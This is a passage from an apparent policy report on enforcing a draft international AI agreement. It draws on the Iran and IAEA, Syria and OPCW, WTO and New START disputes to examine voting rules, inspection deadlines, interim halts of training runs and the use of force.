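The 2025 finding concerned uranium traces that inspectors had found at undeclared sites and that Iran had failed to explain for six years. In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 12 June, the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate were themselves non-compliance, so it did not have to prove that Iran was building a weapon. An AI agreement could likewise require operators to keep complete logs and explain any gaps. The six days of missing logs at the suspected data centre could then be a breach even if inspectors never learned what the chips were doing.

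The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. Iran immediately announced a new enrichment site "in a secure location" (Michigan Public, *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility*, 2025). Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the following day, and the United States later joined. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. Rumours of an Israeli attack preceded the Board's vote, so the timing does not show that the finding caused the war. But the war makes it very hard to tell how Iran would have responded to the finding alone.

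The International Atomic Energy Agency's statute requires its Board to report non-compliance to the UN Security Council but sets no deadline, so a majority can delay a referral without anyone using a veto. The Board first referred Iran in 2006, a little over four months after its 2005 finding of non-compliance. The second referral took fifteen months. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four Western sponsors of that referral said the Board had repeatedly put off reporting Iran to give it more time, but Iran's cooperation did not improve.

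In the meantime, the Board passed two more resolutions. After the first, in November 2025, Iran cancelled an arrangement for resuming inspections at the bombed sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The second resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), recorded that Iran had not remedied the breach in twelve months. The Board finally referred the case to the Security Council on 9 September 2026. Russia, China and Niger voted against, and one member could not vote because it was behind on its dues, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026).

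The two-thirds rule of the chemical weapons and test ban treaties would require 24 votes on the nuclear agency's 35-member Board. The table's last column applies that rule to the Board's actual votes.

| Date | Decision on Iran | For | Against | Abstained | If 24 votes were needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 | Fails by two |
| 4 February 2006 | Referral to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | Passes |
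| 12 June 2025 | Non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | Fails by five |
| 20 November 2025 | Call for full compliance | 19 | 3 | 12 | Fails by five |
| 10 June 2026 | Breach not remedied | 21 | 3 | 10 | Fails by three |
| 9 September 2026 | Referral to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | Fails by one |

Only the 2006 referral would have passed, and none of the six would have if every member had to agree. The comparison is rough, because sponsors who needed more votes would have lobbied harder or offered a weaker text. Still, it shows how much abstentions matter. A member that doesn't want to offend either side can abstain without affecting a simple majority, but when a decision needs two-thirds of the whole council, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

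#### What the votes changed

The 2006 referral led to sanctions because Russia and China had voted for it and did not veto the sanctions in the Security Council. In 2026, they joined Iran in a statement that that year's referral "lacks a legal basis". The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) therefore describes Council action as unlikely. The referral itself imposes no sanctions, as bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) notes. Majority voting let the Board make its 2025 determination despite Russia and China's votes against it, but sanctions still depended on those two governments.

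The votes also failed to restore access. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% before the June 2025 strikes, and it has been unable to verify that stock since. The UK government said Iran let inspectors into no nuclear facilities between the June and September 2026 meetings. Iran, China and Russia reportedly told the Board in a joint statement that full inspections could resume only if attacks stopped and Iran received assurances that they would not recur. The source for this is *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of 'Unprovoked Aggression'*, a translation of Iranian media reports by the Lebanese broadcaster Al-Manar.

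Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, argued that military strikes had made safe access to the sites impossible. That is a reasonable objection to sending inspectors into bombed buildings, especially since a second war began in February 2026. But it does not explain why Iran has provided no updated account of its nuclear material, which it could do without letting inspectors in. It also does not address the original finding, which predates both wars, as The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* notes.

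Iran also attacked the vote itself. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, pointed out that about a third of the Board had opposed the referral or withheld support. A government can more easily call a finding political when its allies have voted against the finding, so a broad majority is worth some delay. Russia and China gave their support after a wait of a few weeks in 2006, but neither did so after the fifteen-month wait that followed June 2025.

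### Syria and the move to a body without a veto

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus. The following year, the OPCW began sending fact-finding teams to investigate reports of further attacks. The teams could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but had no mandate to name the attacker. In August 2015, the Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible. By the end of 2016, it had attributed three chlorine attacks to Syrian government forces and a mustard gas attack to Islamic State.

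Russia, Syria's ally, had voted to create the investigation but turned against it as the findings began to have consequences. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed sanctions based on the investigators' work. On 24 October, Russia vetoed a renewal of the investigators' mandate, two days before they were due to report on a sarin attack in the town of Khan Shaykhun. They reported anyway and held the Syrian government responsible for the attack. Russia then vetoed two more attempts to extend their work, including one for only thirty days, and the mandate ended in November.

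Russia complained that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun or taken their own samples there. This weakened the evidence, although the town was too dangerous for an ordinary site visit. Better procedures might have been a reasonable condition for renewing the mandate, but ending the mandate left nobody with international authority to investigate who was responsible for the next attack.

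Other governments then took the question to the conference of all members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, where Russia had one vote and no veto. The conference can decide by a two-thirds majority of votes cast for or against. In June 2018, it gave the OPCW the power to identify attackers.

| Date | Body | Proposal | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2017 | Security Council | Sanctions over chemical attacks | 9–3, 3 abstentions | Vetoed by Russia and China |
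| 24 October 2017 | Security Council | Renew the joint investigation | 11–2, 2 abstentions | Vetoed by Russia |
| 16 November 2017 | Security Council | Renew the joint investigation | 11–2, 2 abstentions | Vetoed by Russia |
| 17 November 2017 | Security Council | Extend it for thirty days | 12–2, 1 abstention | Vetoed by Russia |
| 27 June 2018 | OPCW conference | Let the OPCW identify attackers | 82–24 | Adopted |
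| 9 July 2020 | OPCW Executive Council | Demand that Syria correct its declarations | 29–3, 9 abstentions | Adopted |
| 21 April 2021 | OPCW conference | Suspend Syria's voting rights | 87–15, 34 abstentions | Adopted |

The rule for counting absent members mattered here too. Both of the conference's decisions would have failed if they had needed votes from two-thirds of all 193 members, or 129 votes. The Executive Council does count its whole membership, and the 2020 demand passed there with one vote to spare.

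Russia argued that only the Security Council could authorise anyone to assign blame. In November 2018, Russia and China asked the conference to reopen the question and lost by 82 votes to 30. Opponents also voted against the budget that would pay for the new investigators, but it passed by 99 to 27. If budgets had required consensus, opponents could have blocked the investigators' funding even though their mandate had been approved.

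Russian officials also used methods that no voting rule covers. In April 2018, the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers after catching them beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague with equipment for breaking into its network. An AI inspectorate would hold more valuable secrets and would probably face more attacks like this.

#### What the move cost

The new investigators worked much more slowly than the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which had assigned blame for the Khan Shaykhun attack less than seven months after it happened. A chlorine attack in Douma killed 43 people in April 2018, when no body had a mandate to name the attacker. The OPCW did not attribute it to the Syrian air force until January 2023. Some of the delay came from setting up a new team. Syria also refused to deal with that team, which had to rely on interviews, laboratory results, satellite images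 and remains of munitions.

A delay of almost five years would be much more damaging in AI. Chemical weapons investigators can still identify an attacker years later, and their finding may support a prosecution. By the time inspectors established who had conducted a secret training run, the developer might have copied the model, used it to build others or released it.

Moving the case from the Security Council to the conference also weakened the available penalties. The Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, whereas the conference's strongest measure in this case was to suspend Syria's rights to vote, sit on the Executive Council and hold office in the OPCW. This was the first time it had suspended a member's rights, but President Bashar al-Assad's government still did not comply. Inspectors got much better cooperation only after rebels overthrew Assad in December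 2024 and the new authorities invited the OPCW back.

Even so, moving the work produced findings that Russia could not suppress. The move was possible because a second treaty body already existed, with trained inspectors and enough members willing to outvote Russia. The United States and China have no equivalent body for AI. A new agreement could create one by letting a conference of all its members order an investigation when the smaller council deadlocks.

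### The inspections nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes challenge inspections very hard to block by vote. But no member is known to have requested one since the convention took effect in 1997, and the OPCW has carried them out only as exercises.

The most favourable explanation for the absence of requests is deterrence. A government that knows inspectors could arrive at short notice may decide not to cheat, and if deterrence worked perfectly, nobody would need to request an inspection. But deterrence cannot be the complete explanation, because Syria's forces used chemical weapons repeatedly while it was a member. Other governments publicly accused it, but none requested a challenge inspection. Deterrence may still have worked on other countries, but the absence of requests does not show whether it did.

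Andersson Sundén and colleagues point to protection by a great power, which fits the case of Syria. There must be other reasons too, because nobody has challenged countries that lack a powerful ally either.

Fear of retaliation can discourage governments from requesting inspections. A government that demands entry to a rival's chemical plant may soon have to admit inspectors to its own. The risk is greatest for countries with large chemical industries and secret defence sites, and these countries often have the intelligence services best placed to notice a violation. The United States and China would face the same risk under an AI agreement, since each has developers whose secrets the other wants.

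The accuser may also fear that inspectors will find nothing. Suppose a government is 60% sure that a site is breaking the rules, and inspectors have an even chance of finding proof if it is. If they find nothing, the probability of a violation falls only to 43%:

P(violation | nothing found) = (0.60 × 0.50) ÷ (0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40) ≈ 0.43

The suspicion would still be serious, but the accused government would announce that inspectors had cleared it. The accuser would have revealed what it suspected, and perhaps how it knew, and would find it harder to get support for a second visit. Cheating is also easier to hide when the accused has several days to prepare, as it may under the chemical convention.

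Fear of abuse is a less convincing explanation for why there have been no requests at all. Governments might hesitate to set a precedent for frivolous challenges, but this is a weak reason not to make a well-founded one. This fear has influenced national law, however. The 1998 American act that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection of a US facility if it could threaten national security, an exception the convention does not contain. A government that reserves this right is also in a poor position to insist that others open their sites.

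Governments have also had less confrontational options than demanding an inspection abroad. After a former Russian spy was poisoned in Salisbury in 2018, Britain invited the OPCW to take samples in England and confirm which nerve agent the attackers had used, rather than asking for an inspection in Russia. Another government cannot refuse such a visit, but the visit is less likely to establish who made the poison.

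Fear of retaliation and fear of a search that finds nothing seem the most persuasive explanations, because both would deter a government from requesting an inspection even if it were certain to get one. Better voting rules would not help with either. Regular visits might, since inspectors who already come every month can look at something suspicious without anyone making an accusation. Giving each side a fixed number of inspections could also make a single request seem less hostile and an empty result less embarrassing.

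### The trade court without judges

Because of reverse consensus, a government that loses a case at the WTO cannot vote down the ruling. It can appeal, and three of the Appellate Body's seven judges then hear the case, but appointing judges to that body still requires ordinary consensus.

In 2016, the United States opposed a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean judge on the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, because it objected to his reasoning in several cases. From 2017, it blocked every appointment to the body. On 10 December 2019, the terms of two of the last three judges expired, leaving too few to hear new appeals. The last judge left a year later. A proposal to start filling the seats eventually gained the support of about 130 members, but the United States repeatedly rejected it, and one objection was enough to block it.

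This gave any government that lost a case its old veto back. The WTO cannot adopt a ruling while an appeal is pending, and an appeal to a court without judges stays pending indefinitely. In December 2022, panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the United States appealed the following month. Indonesia had already done the same after losing a case to the European Union about its nickel exports.

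The United States said that the judges had gone beyond the agreed rules, missed deadlines and treated their earlier rulings as binding precedent. Some other members shared parts of this criticism. Reverse consensus made it hard for governments to correct a ruling they considered wrong, and blocking appointments was one of the few forms of pressure left. This suggests that a system with automatic findings also needs a workable way to review mistakes, though it does not justify disabling the whole court.

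The European Union, China and several other members responded in 2020 by creating a substitute appeal procedure based on arbitration. It works for governments that choose to join, and the United States has not joined. An AI inspection body could use a similar voluntary arrangement for disputes between smaller members, but this would not solve the problem of a great power that refuses to take part.

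Simpler safeguards against this kind of obstruction would keep an official in post until members agree on a successor, and continue last year's budget until they adopt a new one. Both would be useful in the draft agreement, which requires consensus to appoint the Director-General and approve the budget. However, a government that likes the current Director-General could keep them in post indefinitely by rejecting every replacement. A limit of one or two extra years, followed by an automatic handover to a deputy, would reduce that risk.

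### Where blocking moves

Governments that could not stop a finding by vote tried to block it at an earlier or later stage that they still controlled. Iran restricted access and relied on its allies' vetoes over sanctions. Russia ended the joint investigation on Syria, then challenged the mandate and budget of its replacement. The United States could not veto WTO rulings, so it stopped the WTO from appointing the people who reviewed them. Fear of the consequences may be enough to stop governments from requesting a challenge inspection.

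Removing the veto over findings was still worthwhile in the cases of Iran and Syria. Other governments received evidence and could act on it, and the countries protecting the accused had to defend their position openly. But drafters of an AI agreement should not focus only on the final vote. In the power-use case, China or the United States could accept majority voting on violations and still prevent a finding by delaying visas, letting logs expire or refusing to approve a budget. The agreement would need to treat each of these as a reportable failure with its own deadline.

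These four disputes are a poor basis for predicting how often governments would block an AI inspection body. They are well known because governments fought over them, while findings that members accepted without argument attract little attention. An AI agreement would also require the United States and China, both nuclear-armed great powers, to let inspectors into their most valuable companies, and none of the four disputes involved inspections like that. Iran and Syria were much weaker than the countries protecting them, and the WTO does not inspect military or industrial secrets.

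Evidence of AI training may not last as long as nuclear evidence. In 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency was still drawing conclusions from uranium traces left by an Iranian programme that ended in the early 2000s. Iran's delays held up inspectors for years but did not remove every trace. An AI developer might erase the useful records of a training run in an afternoon, so a delay that would only slow nuclear inspectors could leave AI inspectors with nothing to find.

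## How violations are resolved

Governments that accept a finding still have to decide what to do about it. Treaties usually give them a series of steps that starts with a private question and can end with referral to the UN Security Council, and allow time for each. This delay is a problem for AI because a training run may finish before the steps do.

### The usual steps

In the power-use case, the accusing government would first ask the other state to clarify the nineteen days of unusual power use and the missing logs. If the written answer is unconvincing, the two governments consult, and their engineers may go through the records together. A further inspection makes sense if they still disagree about the facts. If the facts show a fault, the inspected state gets a deadline to correct it.

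A compliance determination normally comes later, when the state has missed the deadline for correcting the breach or the breach is too serious for correction alone. The determination makes a remedy possible. If the remedy also fails, members can escalate outside the treaty by going to the Security Council or imposing their own sanctions.

Each step is more public and more burdensome than the last, so an honest government has good reason to settle early, but a dishonest one can go through the steps slowly to gain time. The best step to start with therefore depends on the kind of violation.

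### Errors, disputed readings and deliberate breaches

Technical errors need little more than a correction. The draft agreement requires each state to update its register of large chip clusters at least every 90 days. If the register lists 9,984 chips at a site and inspectors count 10,000, someone probably forgot to list two servers. The state can amend the register by a set date without a council meeting.

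Disputes over how to read the agreement are harder to resolve, because both sides may agree on every number. Suppose a developer declares ten training runs of 2 × 10²³ FLOP each, all with slightly different settings, and keeps the best model. Each run is well below the prohibited level of 10²⁴ FLOP, but together they total twice that level. The draft agreement counts a large search across training settings as a training run, so adding the runs together is a plausible reading, but a developer could honestly have counted them separately. Consultation suits this case, since the two governments mainly need a rule for counting future runs. Punishing the developer for the past runs would be unfair if it had declared them all.

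A government that suspects a deliberate breach should skip the request for clarification and start with a stronger measure, because the request warns the violator, which can then delete records while it drafts an answer. The Chemical Weapons Convention encourages members to ask questions first but lets them demand a challenge inspection at any time. The draft agreement also lets a state with credible information request an inspection without first asking for clarification.

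The accuser often won't know at first whether a violation was deliberate or a mistake. Concealment is probably the best sign of intent, because an operator that misread a rule has little reason to hide its logs. Repetition is another sign. A cheating government will naturally call its breach an error. OPCW staff, for example, spent years consulting Syria about gaps in its chemical declarations, and Assad's government never closed them.

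Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, says the convention does not rank breaches by seriousness, so members decide how to treat each one. Trapp, a chemist who spent 13 years in senior posts at the OPCW, says the organisation was deliberately gentle about administrative failures. When almost a third of members' initial declarations were still missing at the end of 1999, it avoided the word "non-compliance" and sent help. In 2003, members agreed a plan that gave governments two years to pass the necessary laws and set up national authorities, but 97 countries still had work to do in 2013.

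Members were also patient with the two largest owners of chemical weapons, the United States and Russia, when both fell behind in destroying their stockpiles. According to Trapp, members briefly considered the convention's penalties and immediately rejected them as unwise and counterproductive. The final deadline was 2012, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Patience was reasonable because inspectors could watch the declared stockpiles shrink. An AI inspectorate could be equally patient about a late register if it could see how the chips were being used in the meantime.

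### New START's private commission

The New START treaty limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 until it expired in February 2026. It set up a Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two governments discussed problems in private. The commission had to meet at least twice a year, and its first session, in Geneva, lasted 12 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

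The two delegations could settle a question only by agreeing. The US State Department fact sheet *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, 2010) explains that they could also change the treaty's detailed protocol, but not in ways that affected either country's substantive rights or obligations. This worked well for technical matters. In February 2012, for instance, the two countries signed an agreement in Geneva that set rules for demonstrating equipment that handles missile test data and sent any ambiguities back to the commission.

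The commission handled serious disputes less well. Russia complained for years that it could not confirm the United States had permanently converted some bombers and submarine launch tubes, and the two sides never settled the matter. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to resume them. Russia then called off a commission session planned for Cairo that November and suspended its participation in the treaty three months later. The commission could do nothing about this because it could not meet without Russia.

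A similar commission would be the easiest part of an AI agreement to create, and the United States and China already plan regular talks. It could decide how to count ten related training runs, but it would be of little use against a government that had ordered a secret run.

### Deadlines and penalties for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention adds outside pressure to private talks. A member questioned by another must answer within ten days and explain how its answer resolves the doubt. The questioning member can also send its question through the Executive Council, which must forward it within 24 hours and pass on the reply within 24 hours of receiving it. If the reply is inadequate, the Council can have a group of experts examine the evidence, and the questioning member can request a special Council session. After 60 days without a solution, or sooner if the matter is urgent,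 the questioning member can request a special session of all the members.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also gives an accused state the right to use this procedure to ask the Council to clarify doubts about its own conduct. The draft agreement has no equivalent, though one would clearly be useful to an innocent state.

Penalties come under a separate article, *Article XII Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). If a state misses a deadline set by the Council, the conference of all members can suspend that state's rights until it complies. If a prohibited activity could seriously damage the convention's purpose, the conference can recommend collective measures, such as sanctions, and each government decides whether to apply them. The conference must take particularly grave cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.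 Trapp notes that collective measures do not include force, which only the Security Council can order.

Syria's case followed this order. In July 2020, the Council gave the Syrian government 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind three attacks in March 2017. The conference suspended Syria's voting rights more than nine months later, four years after the attacks.

The convention is vague about who decides whether a state is complying. Trapp recalls that some negotiators wanted each government to judge for itself while others expected the Council to do it, and he infers, partly from the voting rules, that the Council has this power. An AI agreement should state outright who decides, since a government accused of a secret training run would dispute the authority of the body judging it.

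### The Iran deal's automatic sanctions

In the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other participants were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The agreement set a time limit for each stage of resolving a dispute.

Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, a participant could take a complaint to a Joint Commission, which had 15 days to resolve it. If the commission failed, foreign ministers had another 15 days. A three-person advisory board could give a non-binding opinion during the ministers' 15 days, and the commission then had five days to consider it. A participant that was still dissatisfied after these 35 days could notify the Security Council that Iran was in significant breach.

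Notification started a 30-day period under a procedure that diplomats called "snapback". The Council would vote on a resolution to continue the relief from sanctions, and the old sanctions would return unless it passed. Russia or China could veto a resolution that imposed sanctions, but vetoing this one would have helped to bring them back.

The United States was the first to try to use it, in August 2020, but failed. It had left the deal two years earlier, and 13 of the Council's 15 members objected, most of them arguing that a country outside the deal could not invoke its procedures.

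Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran resumed talks, let inspectors back in and accounted for its enriched uranium. On 19 September, a resolution to continue the relief won only four votes, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia. Nine members voted against it and two abstained. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin a week later, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

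Iran, Russia and China say that the sanctions have no legal force because the three European governments broke their own promises under the deal and did not properly complete the dispute process. The Europeans reply that they began that process in January 2020 and that Iran had far exceeded the limits on enrichment. The record offers some support for both sides, since the Europeans did begin the process but left the complaint unresolved for more than five years before going to the Council.

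The procedure worked as intended, since the two permanent members that opposed the sanctions could not block them. However, the procedure could not make those members enforce the sanctions. The penalty was also so large that the Europeans hesitated for years to use it, and afterward they had little left to threaten.

An AI agreement could copy the default on a smaller scale. For example, if the United States relaxed its export controls on advanced chips as part of a deal with China, the relaxation could lapse every six months unless both governments renewed it. Either government could then end the benefit without the other's consent, and the loss would be modest enough to make the threat of withdrawal credible.

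### From a question to a remedy in the draft agreement

Under Article XI of the draft agreement, the accusing state first sends a written concern to the accused state and copies it to the Director-General and Executive Council. The accused state must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. Scher and colleagues chose five days because the ten days allowed under the Chemical Weapons Convention seemed too slow for AI, and they think even five may be too long.

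If the answer does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Council to help or to approve a challenge inspection. Once the Council calls for an inspection, the accused state must open the site within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, restrict the state's AI work, make it give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what Article XII calls Protective Actions, which can include military force.

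The Council is the only participant in this process without a deadline. Articles III, X and XI set no time limit for it to approve an inspection, judge a violation or choose a remedy. Scher and colleagues hope the process is fast enough for governments to wait for a ruling before they act alone, but they put no limit on the Council's decision, which is the slowest step. A time limit would also need a rule for what happens if the Council misses it. If a request failed after two days without a decision, a member could block an inspection by saying nothing.

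### If a founding member vetoes the determination

The United States or China can veto a determination against itself. Such a veto blocks all the Council's remedies, including the mild ones, because Article XI makes them depend on a determination.

After a Chinese veto, the United States could still put some pressure on China. It would still have the technical body's evidence, and its inspectors could refuse to approve medium-sized training runs in China. It could also block sales of chip-making equipment, which need the Council's consensus, and veto the technical body's approval of individual chip shipments. These refusals require no vote or proof, so they would probably become the main sanctions between the two powers. China could respond with the same refusals.

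Outside the agreement, the accuser could impose trade restrictions, freeze assets or ban visas. It could also appeal to the Security Council, but the accused has a veto there too. An accused state that left the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still face the use of force.

Article XII lets any party take Protective Actions without a determination, provided it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence, or is about to, in breach of the agreement's limits. Either power can therefore decide alone to attack a suspicious site in the other, but adding monitoring there requires both to agree. Drafters could reverse this by letting the technical body order extra monitoring without a vote and making force much harder to justify.

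### The case for writing force into the treaty

Article XII lists sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on hardware. A government may use force only as a last resort and, except in emergencies, must try other pressure first. It must limit harm to civilians where practical, and may not annex territory or try to overthrow a government. It must also publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The Council reviews each action afterwards.

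Scher and colleagues give two reasons for spelling all this out in a treaty, though they admit that a treaty could leave it unsaid, as similar agreements often do. The threat of force is central to how the agreement deters cheating, and a threat works better when everyone understands it. A written clause also allows drafters to set limits on force. They add that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. In 2025, for example, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites without any treaty clause that allowed it.

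The legal basis is weak, however. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Many lawyers extend this right to an imminent attack, but far fewer would extend it to a computation that might produce a dangerous model. The Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. Article XII also covers countries that never signed the agreement and so never accepted the clause.

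The threshold is also lower than it looks, because under Article II unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits counts as an attempt to create superintelligence. One illegal training run of slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP, less than developers used for some 2025 models, could therefore satisfy the clause. The attacker judges whether its own evidence is credible. If the attacker is the United States or China, it can veto any criticism when the Council reviews the attack.

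Parties promise not to treat a proportionate action as a provocation. A nuclear-armed state seems very unlikely to keep that promise if another nuclear-armed state launches an air strike on one of its data centres. The clause could also discourage honest declarations. The agreement gathers chips into known facilities partly so that other governments can disable them, so a government that feared an attack would have a reason to keep some chips elsewhere. An attack could destroy the evidence too, and inspections might not resume afterwards, as the IAEA's loss of access to Iran's uranium after the strikes suggests.

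On balance, the limits in Article XII are more useful than its permission to use force. Drafters could keep the ban on annexation, the public statement and the duty to try other measures first, without declaring in advance that force is lawful. The threat of force would still exist, and governments might find the agreement easier to sign.

### Whether the training run could finish first

Suppose a government hides 1,000 H100 chips and starts a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. At the speed the draft agreement assumes, the run takes 11.7 days. A rival raises its concern on day 3, which would be very fast.

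The Iran deal had a separate timetable for access to undeclared sites. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to agree on access. If they failed, the Joint Commission had seven days to decide, by at least five of its eight votes, what Iran must do. Iran then had three days to comply. The United States, its three European allies and the EU together held five votes, exactly the number needed. The table applies those rules and the draft agreement's to the hidden run, assuming that governments use all the time each rule gives them and that the draft's Council decides at once.

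| Step | Draft agreement | Iran deal |
|---|---|---|
| Rival raises its concern | Day 3 | Day 3 |
| Accused state acknowledges it | Day 4.5 | No such step |
| Time for an answer or first talks ends | Day 8 | Day 17 |
| Decision on access | Day 8 at the earliest | Day 24 |
| Inspectors enter | Day 9 at the earliest | Day 27 |
| Penalties take effect | No deadline | Day 68 |

Under the draft agreement, inspectors could arrive when the run was 77% complete. If the Council took three days to decide, the inspectors would arrive too late. Under the Iran deal's rules, they would arrive about two weeks after the run ended, and sanctions would follow six weeks after that.

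Whether inspectors could interrupt a training run in time depends heavily on the number of chips. With 10,000, the run takes 28 hours, so it would be over before the accused government had to acknowledge the question. With 100, it takes 117 days, and inspectors could interrupt it under either timetable, but clusters that small are also the hardest to find. With the same number of chips, changing an existing model is faster. The draft prohibits more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on older models, and 1,000 chips could reach that limit in 28 hours.

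Shorter deadlines would help only a little. An accuser that skipped the request for clarification and won immediate approval on day 3 could have inspectors inside by day 4. It would still have to notice the run that early and know where to send them.

### Halting work while governments decide

An interim halt stops the suspected work until inspectors have examined it. In the example, a halt on day 3 would stop the run about a quarter of the way through. If the suspicion proved false, the developer could resume from its last saved copy of the model, so it would lose time but very little work.

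The draft agreement lets the technical body order a broader halt as well as pause declared runs. If the body cannot tell whether chips at a site are doing prohibited work, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors must verify that they stay off. The missing logs in the power-use case might justify such an order. But the United States and China can each veto the order, so this power is weakest in the countries with the largest data centres.

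None of these powers works at a hidden site. Inspectors can watch a power meter at a declared data centre, but only the accused government can stop work at a site it denies having. An interim halt is therefore much more effective against the misuse of known chips than against the use of secret ones.

Rivals could also abuse halts. If every request for a challenge inspection brought a six-day halt, a rival that aimed all twenty of a year's inspections at one site could close it for 120 days. At the draft's prices, a site with 10,000 H100s has chips worth about $312 million. If that value is spread over a four-year life, each idle day wastes about $214,000, before counting staff and lost customers. A large company could bear this cost for a week, but losing time to a competitor would hurt it more.

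Requiring two independent positive tests before a halt, as in the earlier example, would prevent most false halts. The accuser could also have to pay for halts that prove unjustified, just as a state may have to pay for an abusive inspection request under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

A milder halt would leave the chips on but slow the connections between them, which the draft allows the technical body to do. Slowing the connections for a week could stop a training run while the site continued to answer users' questions. This seems the best first measure because it would disrupt an innocent operator much less, so governments might accept it without a vote.

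Scher and colleagues mention a more drastic option that they left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's chip clusters that would let either country shut the clusters down permanently. Nobody could then veto a halt, but each government would have to trust that its rival would never use the switches in an unrelated crisis and that hackers would never gain control of them.

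### How a remedy reaches the company

A council can tell a state to stop a training run, but the state needs the legal power to make its developer obey. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to pass national legislation, according to the OPCW's summary. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures* lists what such laws should cover, including monitoring the chemical industry, hosting international inspections and prosecuting offenders. Even the United States was late in passing its law and declaring its industrial sites, according to Trapp.

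Neither of the two main AI powers seems ready. In the Slovenian newspaper Delo, the researchers Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin write that no US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The White House accord does not require it either, and the president's new Super Intelligence Force is not a regulator. If a council called for a halt to an American run, the president would probably have to rely on emergency or national security laws written for other purposes, and the developer could challenge the order in court.

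China's government has more power over its companies, but Lee and Hedlin say that power is scattered among several agencies, some of which lack technical skill. Many of the most capable experts work in private research institutes that cannot demand access to advanced models, inspect a company's logs or force it to change anything.

The government first needs the power to open the company's records, because it has five days to provide clarification and the company holds the information it needs. If getting the logs through a court takes three weeks, the government will miss the deadline even if it is acting in good faith. National law should therefore let an agency preserve and read the records immediately, with a judge reviewing the order soon afterwards.

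Fines need to reflect the chance of getting caught. If a secret run would be worth $1 billion to a developer and inspectors would detect half of such runs, only a fine above $2 billion would make cheating unprofitable on average. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would make almost no difference. The draft agreement requires penalties that deter prohibited research but leaves the amounts to each country.

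If a violation requires surrendering hardware, the chips may belong to a cloud company that did not know what its customer was doing. Scher and colleagues note that the US government can take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation. Taxpayers might then pay for a developer's violation unless the law let the government recover the money from the developer.

If the training run has already finished, stopping work and seizing chips does not get rid of the illegal model. Article XI does not list deletion as a remedy, although its list is open-ended. A government could order the developer to erase the weights and any models built from them, but inspectors could not prove that nobody had kept a copy. Inspectors could give declared data centres the model's digital fingerprint and check that nobody ran the model there. Someone might still run a copy on a small cluster that inspectors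 did not know about.

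## Joint inspection compared with national assessments

A government that suspects a rival's developer of breaking its commitments can make a national assessment without waiting for a council. This is a judgement on compliance that the government reaches alone, from its own evidence. No other state can veto the assessment, but the evidence is hard to get because in AI much of it is inside buildings that only the rival can grant access to.

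### What one government can learn alone

Released models are the easiest to examine. If a developer publishes a model's weights, as many Chinese companies do, a foreign government can run the model on its own machines indefinitely. If the developer only sells online access, testers can buy an account, though the company may notice them and close it. In both cases, testing begins after training has finished and misses any model that a company keeps for internal use.

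Satellites can show roughly how big a data centre is. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, treats satellite images, news reports and social media posts as supplementary evidence, because a determined government could evade them, for example by building underground or underwater. But few companies know how to build underwater data centres, and their staff might reveal the project.

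A satellite image of a data centre reveals little about the work inside. Suppose an analyst correctly estimates that a site has 10,000 H100 chips. At the speed the draft agreement assumes, those chips could complete about 25 prohibited training runs in a month, or none, and the site could look much the same either way. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that the same chips can do almost any computation, so knowing what hardware a rival owns does not reveal how the rival uses it. War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, similarly points out that data centres and their power sources are visible, but it takes an agreement to make operators produce their usage logs.

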